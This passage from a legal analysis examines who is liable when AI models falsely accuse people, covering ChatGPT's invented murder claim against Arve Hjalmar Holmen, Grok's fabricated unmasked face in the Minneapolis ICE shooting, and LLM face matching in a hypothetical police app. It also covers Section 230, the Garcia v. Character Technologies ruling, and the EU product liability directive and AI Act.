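The Munich reasoning also fits a company that is both developer and publisher. An integrator that builds a foundation model into a police product usually chooses the instructions, the documents the model can consult and what appears on the screen. That makes the integrator the more natural publisher, and the developer can say that it never controlled or saw the answer. The claimant can reply that the accusation still came from the developer's model and that no human wrote it. A court that accepted the Munich argument that victims should not be left with nobody to sue would probably be satisfied once the integrator was liable.

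### Holmen and the duty to be accurate

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. The answer described him as a murderer serving 21 years for killing two of his sons and trying to kill the third. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority.

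Holmen would have had a weak defamation claim because he was the only known reader, but data protection law does not require that anyone else saw the error. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, requires personal data to be accurate and requires whoever decides how the data is used to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. A task force of European data protection authorities, reporting on ChatGPT in 2024, considered that warnings about unreliable output help users but do not satisfy the accuracy rule. On that view, the disclaimers that helped OpenAI in Georgia would not be enough to comply with the GDPR.

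OpenAI responded that the error came from an older version and that ChatGPT can now search the web. noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model even if users no longer saw it. OpenAI can also argue that the rule requires reasonable steps, and that a model predicting words does not hold a record on Holmen as a police database would. The last argument is serious when applied to the model but weaker when applied to its output, which was plainly a statement about an identifiable man.

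No decision on Holmen's complaint appears to be public. A dispute over which country's regulator should decide it may be one reason for the delay. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, and Austria's regulator passed an earlier noyb complaint to Ireland. noyb directed Holmen's complaint at the American parent to keep the case in Norway. A regulator could order changes or impose a fine, but Holmen would have to go to court for compensation.

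### An arrest based on a chatbot's answer

Suppose a detective asks a chatbot which local men have convictions for a certain kind of robbery. The model merges two biographies, as Bing did with the Battles, and the detective arrests the innocent man. His defamation claim would be stronger than Walters's because he is a private person, who would not need to prove actual malice to recover his actual losses, and because jail is an obvious harm. Publication to a single reader is enough in the United States. English law also requires serious harm to reputation. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) thinks this is hard to show when the only reader disbelieves the statement. An arrest would make serious harm much easier to show.

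The detective plainly believed the answer, but a developer would argue that no reasonable officer could have, given the warnings. The claimant argues against the detective that the answer was no basis for an arrest, and against the developer that a sensible reader would take it as fact. These arguments are compatible, because someone can reasonably believe a newspaper report and still have no right to arrest anyone based on it. But a jury would hear both, and proof that the detective ignored warnings would also help the developer.

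Fault would be the hardest element to prove. The first person a model wrongly accuses cannot have warned the developer, so he cannot use Starbuck's strategy. Complaints from Battle, Walters and others show that developers knew of this kind of error, but after Walters, general knowledge of such errors is not enough in Georgia. The claimant would need an expert to identify a precaution and show that a reasonable developer would have taken it. One candidate is a rule that the model should not attribute a crime to a private person unless it can cite a source that mentions both. The expert could test how many false accusations the rule would have prevented and how many useful answers it would have blocked.

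The exact words of the conversation would matter too, because if the detective had asked whether a particular man was the robber, the developer could argue that the accusation started with the police. The chat log is also likely to be the only proof, since Walters and Riehl could not get ChatGPT to repeat its error a day later. If the detective deleted the chat before the claimant learned of it, the claimant would depend on the developer's records.

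He may also miss the deadline to sue. Georgia and England generally allow one year for defamation claims, and some people wrongly arrested after face searches did not learn for years that software had played a part. Some American courts start the period later when the statement was hidden from its subject, and English judges can extend it, but neither exception is certain. A developer sued in time would still argue that the detective's decision was a superseding cause, and it might claim the protection many states give to people who report crimes to the police in good faith. That protection exists to encourage witnesses, so it fits a software company badly. In the United States, it is also unsettled whether platform immunity covers text generated by a company's own model.

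The GDPR would give the same man a better claim against the developer. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that compensation requires fault, but that courts must presume fault unless the company proves it was not responsible. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would do, and under this rule OpenAI would have had to supply it. The claimant would still have to show that the false answer, and not just the detective's failure to check it, caused his loss of liberty.

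## Chatbots asked to name a face: could their developers be liable?

The false accusation against Mark Walters began with a web address, but many foundation models can now also read and generate pictures. A user can upload a photograph of a stranger and ask who it is, or ask for a clearer version of a hidden face. If the result is wrong, the model's developer may be the only company that handled the picture.

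### The face that Grok invented

On 7 January 2026 a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X uploaded frames from a bystander's video and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Grok made up the covered part of the face. Pictures of an unmasked man spread with the name Steve Grove, but several news organisations identified the officer as Jonathan Ross.

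Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and says he has never been to Minnesota, woke to find strangers attacking his Facebook page. Meta then removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. People also targeted Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the newspaper believed it faced a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* also mentions harassment and damage to the men's reputations. None of these accounts mentions a lawsuit.

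Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who analyses digital images, told NPR that AI enhancement tends "to hallucinate facial details". The frames contained no information about what was under the mask, so the model could only draw a plausible face based on its training pictures.

If the two men sued xAI, the gun shop owner would have the better case on causation. He resembles the generated picture, so he can argue that it led people to him. But nobody has established where the name came from. If someone attached it to the picture for a reason other than the resemblance, the picture only made a false rumour look confirmed. The publisher's trouble seems to have come from having that name, and would probably have happened whatever face Grok generated.

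A defamation claim would be stronger than Walters's in one respect. Frederick Riehl, the only reader of the false statement about Walters, was shown warnings and doubted the statement. The X users who asked Grok to remove a mask also knew the picture was generated, but people who came across it later did not.

Grok has also misidentified people in photographs. In August 2025 AFP reported that Grok had identified a photograph of a starving nine-year-old in Gaza as one of a Yemeni girl taken in 2018. After the shooting at Sydney's Bondi Beach that December, it misidentified a picture of Ahmed al Ahmed, who had disarmed one of the attackers, as one of an Israeli hostage. Grok accused nobody of a crime in either case, so a claim for damages based on these errors would be hard to make.

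No police force appears to have publicly acknowledged arresting someone because a general-purpose model named them. The known arrests followed searches on face-matching software. A more immediate danger may be an officer asking a chatbot to sharpen a blurred still and then running the result through that software, which would return real people who resemble a face the chatbot invented. Defendants could detect this if they received every edited copy of the probe image, the seventh item on Francisco Arteaga's list.

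### What developers allow

Some developers train their models to refuse to name people. In September 2023 OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for GPT-4V, one of its early models that could read images. The card reported that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone from a photograph. Anthropic's documentation stated in 2025 that its Claude models would not name people in images.

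Companies also ban some uses of AI by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbade facial recognition databases made without the consent of the people in them, and live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. In May 2024 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, barred US police departments from using that service for facial recognition.

A chatbot banned from naming people can still be asked whether two photographs show the same person. For an officer who has a suspect's booking photograph, that answer is as useful as a name. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question of this kind, and the only refusals or invalid answers came in audio tasks.

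Developers also have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, ran four such models on their own hardware. The developer can forbid a use in the model's licence, but it does not receive users' pictures and has no account to close.

### How well general-purpose models match faces

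Researchers usually test these models on pairs of photographs. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested open-weight models on 6,000 pairs from each of several standard collections, asking whether both photographs showed the same person. The correct answer was yes for half of the pairs, and several models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The collections' licences prevented the researchers from testing commercial models.

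In later studies, researchers asked for a similarity score instead so they could vary the threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match rate and the miss rate are equal.

| Study | Test | General-purpose model | Dedicated face model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel | Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), photographs from the web: correct answers | 93.3% (Qwen2-VL-7B) | 99.8% |
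| Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel | AgeDB-30, photographs taken decades apart: correct answers | 66.0% (Qwen2-VL-7B) | 98.3% |
| Elobaid | Balanced Faces in the Wild: correct answers | 90.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Not tested |
| Estrada-Real and colleagues | 200,000 pairs from LFW: equal error rate | 1.3% (Gemma 4 31B) | 5.6% |
| Estrada-Real and colleagues | The same pairs: true pairs missed when 1 stranger in 10,000 passes | 21.4% (Gemma 4 31B) | 6.1% |

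Gemma's apparent lead over the dedicated models in the fourth row may reflect a problem with the test. The dedicated models missed about 6% of true pairs at both strict settings. Their miss rate hardly changed with the threshold, which suggests that some photographs failed for a fixed reason, perhaps because the software cropped the wrong face. In the earlier test, which used ready-cropped pictures, a dedicated model got 99.8% of LFW pairs right. The last row matters more for police work, which needs strict thresholds, but even that row's threshold would produce 100 false matches in a gallery of a million.

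Accuracy also varies by group, in ways a buyer could not predict from how dedicated software has performed. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94.5% of pairs right for Black women and for white men but 80.1% for Asian women, though the test had only 120 pairs per group. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested small open-weight models on the IJB-C collection and found that white people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models that gave usable scores. On a second collection, built to compare ethnic groups, the best general-purpose model had an equal error rate of 34%.

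These models may also rely on things other than the face. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), co-written by Anil Jain, Ed Bridges's expert witness, found that general-purpose models did better when the picture showed more than a tightly cropped face. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tested 36 models on doctored versions of well-known images, and some often named a person whom the researchers had erased from the picture. Its strictest measure required a model to state what was factually wrong, which Gemini 3.8 Flash did 37.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 26.3%. If a model can recognise a famous photograph from the rest of the scene, it might also link a suspect to a crime because of a jacket or a shopfront in the picture.

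None of these tests shows how well the strongest commercial models of late 2026 match faces in security footage. Those models may do much better, but a buyer would have to test them to find out.

### A police app built on a foundation model

Suppose a software company, the integrator, sells police an app. An officer uploads a still of a burglar, and a dedicated face-search program finds the twenty closest booking photographs. A foundation model, which the integrator licenses from its developer, then compares each photograph with the still, picks one and writes a paragraph of reasons. The man it picks was at work during the burglary. A detective gets a warrant, and the man spends four months in jail. He can sue the detective on the grounds Alain Vizcay Osorio is using in Kentucky, but he also wants to sue the developer.

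The man's best authority for calling the software a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida about a different kind of harm. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed.

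Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, information or words as products. But Garcia also complained about how the company had built the app, which did not check users' ages and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims arose from design defects like these, and not from the ideas expressed in it. She drew on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the Lyft app, hit someone. That claim was about the app's design, not any message it conveyed.

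The jailed man should therefore argue that the app's design lacked something, not that the paragraph was false, because a false paragraph is information. The most obvious omission is a "none of these" answer. An app that always picks somebody will be wrong whenever the burglar is not among the twenty.

A threshold would help only if someone set it for the particular model. In the tests by Estrada-Real and colleagues, fewer than 1.3% of strangers scored as high as 0.80 with Gemma, but about 3% or more did with another model, Ovis. An integrator that switched models and kept its old threshold could more than double its false matches without noticing. With twenty innocent candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 23% at a 1.3% false-match rate and 2% at a 0.1% rate. Both figures are probably too low, since the candidates are there because they look like the burglar.

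These complaints are all about the integrator, which wrote the instructions and left out the threshold. To hold the developer liable, the man has to argue that the model should have refused the task. OpenAI's 98% refusal rate helps show that refusing is practical, at least for naming people. The developer can answer, much as Amazon might in Christopher Gatlin's case, that other customers compare faces for harmless reasons, and that a blanket refusal would penalise them for one customer's misuse. The man has a stronger argument if he proposes a narrower refusal, triggered when the integrator's instructions, which a hosted model receives with every request, mention suspects or booking photographs.

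#### Warnings, and uses the developer forbade

A developer's warnings normally go to the integrator, since the developer may never deal with the police. As in Gatlin's case, another general warning that matches can be wrong would achieve little. Conway noted that under Florida law a failure-to-warn claim cannot succeed if the user already knew of the danger or did not read the existing warnings. Garcia's claim survived that rule because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the risks.

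The written reasons need a different warning, which few detectives will have heard. Estrada-Real and colleagues note that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached its decision, and that other researchers have found explanations citing facial features that nobody can verify. An officer who reads that two men share "a similar oval face shape" may assume that the software matched them for that reason. The jailed man would still need evidence that the detective would have acted differently if warned.

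If its policy forbade police face matching, the developer will call the app a misuse. Amazon can make the same argument against Gatlin, and the reply in both cases is that a company that bans a use has foreseen it. The argument is weaker for a developer that hosts its model than for Amazon, because the model interprets each instruction and could be trained to decline. A developer that released its weights has a stronger argument, because it cannot see the instructions and an integrator can train the refusals out. It can then argue that somebody else altered the product after release.

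#### Who caused the arrest

As in Gatlin's case, the developer will say that the detective's decision was a superseding cause. It can also blame the integrator, which instructed the model to choose. This second argument is strong if the developer's own tests show that the model would have declined to choose if given the option.

In Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026), police researchers describe how an uncertain prediction becomes an operational decision, using the example of software that scores neighbourhoods for crime risk. Once the software flags a place, the police ask what to do about it and stop asking how certain the prediction was. This helps the jailed man argue that such reliance was foreseeable, but it also helps the developer, since officers relied on predictions this way with software that had nothing to do with foundation models.

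A written explanation may make this worse. A detective can copy a fluent paragraph about brows and jawlines into a warrant application, where a judge may mistake it for an examiner's opinion. If that happened, the man could show that a feature of the model, and not only the detective's carelessness, helped get the warrant signed. He would need both the app's log and the warrant application to show this.

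### When the model is a component

The developer's best defence is probably the component-part rule, which generally protects the supplier of a part that isn't defective. Under the version applied in Conway, the supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

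Garcia alleged that Google was a component supplier. The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model, and Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google". Conway held that using similar technology, which Google had made public, would not make Google a supplier. The claim survived because Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app.

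On participation, Conway relied on Google's supply of computing power, without which Garcia said the app could not have existed. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a car seat maker had worked with Saturn, the car company, on the seats' design, but that work did not count as participating in integrating them into the car. Google's spokesperson denied that the company had made the app "or any component part of it", according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai*.

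The computing point is the weakest part of this reasoning. Renting out processors does not show that the provider helped to fit a model into an app, and if it did, every cloud provider would be exposed to liability. The point made more sense in Garcia's case because of the other alleged ties between the companies. In a separate ruling that Google might have aided the wrongdoing, Conway also relied on claims that Google's own researchers had warned of the dangers and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies.

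A developer that sells the same model to every customer at a published price looks more like the seat maker. The jailed man would have to show either that the model was defective as a general-purpose model or that the developer helped to build the app. A model that compares faces badly is not obviously defective, any more than a kitchen scale is defective for weighing gold badly. Evidence of participation would be more promising:

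- the developer's engineers wrote or revised the instructions that told the model to pick a suspect;
- it trained a version of the model on booking photographs for this integrator;
- it switched off refusals for the integrator's account.

Evidence that the developer removed a precaution for a police product would probably be the most damaging, because it would show that the developer knew the use was risky. The contract and the account settings would show whether this happened, and the integrator might hand them over willingly to share the blame.

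No court will test Conway's reasoning on Garcia's facts unless the case reopens. The parties agreed to settle on 7 January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Conway had taken Garcia's allegations as true, so her order did not establish that the app was defective or that Google supplied any part of it.

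Commentators disagree about how much to build on this early win. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* finds existing law flexible enough to handle AI harms without new doctrines. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is gloomier, suggesting that such wins may give claimants false hope or that the lawsuits may overwhelm the AI industry. Both readings depend on how courts handle evidence, which this case will not show because it settled.

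### Section 230 and generated answers

In the United States, a developer might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", which is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's false post. The dispute is about whether a chatbot's answer counts as information from somebody else.

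The argument for immunity is that chatbots draw on other people's material. A model learns from other people's text and pictures, and a chatbot that searches the web may summarise what it finds. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result showed the words "indecency with a child" next to Colin O'Kroley's name because a Texas court publication had listed his unrelated case just after a child abuse case. A federal appeals court held Google immune because someone else had written the words and an automatic process had only shortened them. If a chatbot repeated a stranger's post that Steve Grove was the officer in Minneapolis, xAI could rely on that decision.

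The argument against immunity is that the statute also makes a company a content provider if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site lost its immunity for questions that required users to reveal their sex and sexual orientation. A chatbot that generates an answer contributes more to the content than a site that writes a questionnaire. The user who uploaded the masked officer's picture provided the frame and the request, but Grok alone generated the lower half of the face. The paragraph in the police app likewise doesn't exist until the model writes it.

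In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, a proposal for assigning responsibility for AI, the communication scholar Hilbert (2026) considers the immunity irrelevant when a model generates its own output. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law in Congress, have also said it does not cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. None of these views binds a court. The defendants in Garcia did not make the immunity one of their main arguments, so Conway did not need to decide the point.

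Courts have decided related questions about social media. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a platform's algorithmic recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. Other appeals courts disagree, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. In the California case *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a judge distinguished decisions about publishing, which the statute protects, from decisions about design, which it does not. Hilbert reports that a jury then awarded compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google. In 2023, the federal judge handling the wider group of lawsuits over teenagers' social media use also rejected part of the companies' Section 230 defence in an *Order granting and denying in part* the motions to dismiss.

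The jailed man's arguments could conflict. To defeat the immunity, he says the developer itself created the paragraph. The developer then replies that its own words are speech protected by the US Constitution, and that words are not a product. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that chatbot output is speech "at this stage", so that question remains open. The man can avoid most of the conflict by suing over the missing threshold and the missing "none of these" answer. He can state that complaint without mentioning what the paragraph said, which Hilbert treats as a test of whether a claim falls outside the immunity.

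### What courts have held and what scholars propose

Hilbert argues that US courts are converging on holding AI companies responsible, and cites Garcia, Anderson, K.G.M. and *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). In Mobley, a judge let a rejected job applicant sue a supplier of screening software as an agent of the employers that used it. But the courts in Mobley and Garcia ruled only on allegations, and Anderson and K.G.M. concerned social media. No court in the four cases decided whether a foundation model's developer must compensate someone whom a customer's product misidentified.

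Hilbert's own scheme would grade each organisation's responsibility by how specifically its choices shaped the harmful output. The developer would be responsible for the model's general tendencies and known failures, and the deployer for its use, audience and safeguards. For the police app, most of the responsibility would fall on the integrator and the police, unless the developer had adapted the model for them.

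He also proposes a presumption of defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This would greatly help the jailed man, because the developer has the test results and he does not. The developer could fairly object that it would have to defend an app it did not design, with instructions and a threshold it may never have seen. A court could meet this objection by applying the presumption to the integrator first, and to the developer only if records show that it hosted the model or helped adapt it.

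## The European Union's product liability directive and AI Act

Courts in the European Union (EU) will soon be able to presume that a product is defective, much as Hilbert proposes. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, without proof of fault. It settles several points that Christopher Gatlin will have to argue in court in Missouri, but it doesn't cover much of the harm caused by a wrongful arrest.

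The directive covers products that a company first places on the EU market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives 9 December, the date in the original text. A correction has since changed it to 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Older products stay under a 1985 directive, so face-search software that a police force bought in 2024 will mostly remain under the old rules. An update can bring the software under the new ones if it counts as a substantial modification. To qualify, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a danger, unless product safety law sets its own test. Adding a foundation model that picks the suspect might qualify, but a routine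 improvement in accuracy would not.

### Which countries have passed the law

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as the governing parties announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the law was published on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

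A claimant in a country that missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law cannot rely on it directly against a company, because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, which might be enough to bring software under an old statute that defines a product loosely. If it is not, the claimant may be able to sue the state for its delay under *Francovich v Italy* (1991).

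### Software as a product

Under the directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. This rule would defeat an argument that Amazon Web Services can make in Missouri, that it never transferred a product, because Rekognition stays in Amazon's data centres.

Information is still not a product. An Austrian newspaper columnist advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a face-search program could argue that a name on a screen is also only advice. The claimant can answer, as Megan Garcia did in her case against Character Technologies, that his complaint is about the program's design,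 not its words.

He must still show a defect, which means that the product lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong match does not prove a defect, since a search that returns lookalikes may be working as designed. The existence of a better product does not prove one either. But the court must consider foreseeable use, including careless misuse that is not unreasonable, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A disclaimer like the one on Clearview's results would therefore protect a company less than it might in the United States.

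### The developer of a component

Suppose the integrator sells the police app from the earlier example to a German force in January 2027. The foundation model again picks a man who was at work during the burglary, and he spends four months in custody. He can sue the integrator as the app's manufacturer, and he can sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the app defective. The directive mentions AI systems but not models. However, a component can be any tangible or intangible item, so a model almost certainly qualifies as one.

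The developer has a defence similar to the American component-part rule. It is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. This defence is strong if the integrator left out a "none of these" answer that the model could have given. It is weaker if the developer changed a hosted model after the app went on sale and the new version picks suspects more readily, because a manufacturer remains responsible for defects in software it still controls.

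If the developer is outside the EU, the man can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. When nobody in the EU can be identified as responsible, a distributor becomes liable unless it names its supplier or another responsible company within a month of being asked. This rule would not have helped Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma grandmother, find out whose software misidentified her, because the police are users rather than distributors and have no such duty.

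#### Models that anyone can download

The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. An integrator that builds such a model into its app is liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who wrote the model are not.

Many open-weight models come from companies, however, and a free release can still be commercial. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union also describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, study, change and share the software. A licence that forbids police face matching arguably does not fit that description. Such a ban could help a developer defend against a misuse claim in the United States, but the developer might lose the European exemption as a result. No court has yet ruled on this question.

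### Evidence and presumptions

Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees documents or attends hearings. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that a non-specialist can understand.

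NEC refused to give details of its training photographs in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police. Under the directive, a defendant that ignored a disclosure order would face a presumption that its product was defective. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that Denmark's draft lets courts make a defendant compile new documents, while Finland's limits orders to existing evidence.

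The directive's disclosure rule applies only to the two sides of a lawsuit. If a misidentified man sues a software company but the police hold the search records, national law decides whether he can get them. The company can also use the disclosure rule to request his evidence.

A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctions, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. A false match will rarely count as an obvious malfunction, because everyone involved in face searches expects some false matches.

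A broader presumption covers claimants for whom technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They have to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm, and need not explain how the AI works. This considerably eases the burden of proof in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact before accepting it. For example, an expert could run the app on 1,000 burglary stills after removing the culprits from the candidate lists. If the app still named somebody in 990 cases, a judge could reasonably find a defect likely.

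If the man establishes a defect and his harm is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. He could use earlier wrongful arrests to show that the harm is typical. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and the man must still prove that he was harmed.

The defendant can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defence will not work for false matches, which NIST has measured for years, but it might work for strange behaviour that appears only when someone combines a foundation model with other software. Covington reports that Finland's draft omits the defence.

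### The detective no longer reduces the company's liability

American developers will probably rely most heavily on the argument that a detective's decision was a superseding cause. The directive greatly weakens this argument, because a company's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together caused the harm. The directive gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. A detective who trusts the app too much is more sympathetic and more predictable than a hacker.

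The company can still argue that the defect did not cause the harm, for instance because a witness had already named the man. It can also point out that foreseeable use covers "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and that an arrest based on a match alone is unlawful. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the quoted words come from the directive's explanation of obvious malfunctions, and a detective who consults an app before gathering more evidence is using it lawfully.

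If the integrator and developer are both liable, the man can recover everything from either, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other. It may also be able to claim from the police, if national law allows. A contract cannot limit what the companies owe him. His own fault can reduce the sum, so a claimant in Gatlin's position who cut off his ankle monitor might lose part of his award.

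A misidentified person has three years to sue, starting when he knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. This helps people who learn late that software played a part in their arrest. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

### What an arrest costs and what the directive covers

The directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

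An arrest is not itself one of the harms the directive covers. A person who breaks a wrist during the arrest has a claim, and so might Porcha Woodruff, who went to hospital with contractions after Detroit police released her. The man in the app example has no claim under the directive unless he fell ill or suffered other covered harm, even if the app was badly designed.

Suppose he earns €3,000 a month. After his release, a doctor diagnoses him with post-traumatic stress disorder, which keeps him off work for three more months and requires €4,000 of therapy.

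| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? | Other possible source in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost in custody | €12,000 | Probably not | State compensation for detention |
| Four months without liberty | €9,000 at €75 a day | No | State compensation for detention |
| Therapy | €4,000 | Yes | Negligence claim |
| Pay lost through illness after release | €9,000 | Yes | Negligence claim |
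| Suffering caused by the illness | Set by the court | Yes, because German law allows it | Negligence claim |
| Damage to reputation | Set by the court | No | Negligence claim |

The directive would cover €13,000 of his €25,000 in lost pay and medical costs. In 2020, Germany set compensation at €75 a day for people who are held in custody and then cleared. The state pays this whether or not the police were at fault, and also compensates for proven financial losses.

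A court might also doubt whether the app or the arrest caused the illness. The rule on third parties should help him, because the defect harmed him by leading to his custody. A company would reply that product law exists to prevent injuries from unsafe products, and that illness after an arrest is too remote from that purpose. National courts usually decide causation, so answers may differ between countries.

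#### What national law fills in

Countries decide how to calculate compensation and whether to pay for suffering. Within limits, they can remove the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. On most other points they may not make the directive's protection stricter or looser, but differences are appearing. Covington notes that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden use less demanding terms for the difficulties that trigger the broader presumption. Judges may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

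The directive also leaves other claims in place. Germany's ordinary negligence law protects personal freedom as well as life, health and property, so the man could sue the developer for the custody itself. This claim requires fault, but since 1968 German courts have generally made manufacturers disprove fault once a claimant has proved a defect. If he has a diagnosed illness, he can also bring a claim under the directive and may be able to use what the company discloses in both claims.

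The European Convention on Human Rights gives people unlawfully detained by the police a right to compensation. An arrest based on reasonable suspicion is lawful even if the suspect turns out to be innocent, so an innocent suspect faces much the same argument over corroboration as Alain Vizcay Osorio. EU law also requires states to compensate people harmed by unlawful police use of their data.

### What the AI Act requires for a face search

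The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state. It imposes safety duties and lets authorities fine those who break them. It does not itself give a misidentified person a claim for damages, but a breach of those duties could help that person prove that the AI system was defective.

Reed and colleagues note that the Act calls the organisation that develops an AI system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The integrator is therefore the provider of the police app, and the police force is its deployer. The company that trained the foundation model is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties.

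Software that identifies people at a distance by searching a database of faces is "high-risk" under the Act. Unlocking a phone is not. As adopted in 2024, the Act imposes these duties, among others:

| Duty | Who owes it | Use to a misidentified person |
|---|---|---|
| State the system's accuracy in its instructions, including for particular groups where appropriate | Provider | Shows what the police could have known about errors |
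| Use suitable and sufficiently representative training data | Provider | Supports a claim that one group faced more false matches |
| Build in logs of each search, the database used, the image that led to a match and the people who verified it | Provider | Supplies some of what Francisco Arteaga had to ask for |
| Use suitable images and assign trained people to oversee the system | Deployer | Supports a claim against police who searched with a bad still |
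| Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, for logs each controls | Preserves evidence, though perhaps not for long enough |

The required logs do not expressly include the similarity score or the other candidates. Kimberlee Williams's case became public years after her arrest. A police force that had kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted them by then.

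#### Two people must check the match

At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before a deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities from it.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts a lookalike 30% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both accept the lookalike 9% of the time. If the second knows the first one's answer and agrees with it 80% of the time, both would accept the lookalike 24% of the time. The AI Act's requirement that reviewers verify a match separately therefore matters a great deal. Even separate reviewers see the same resemblance, so the real figure would be above 9%. In Woodruff's case, an examiner, a second analyst and a manager all accepted the wrong woman.

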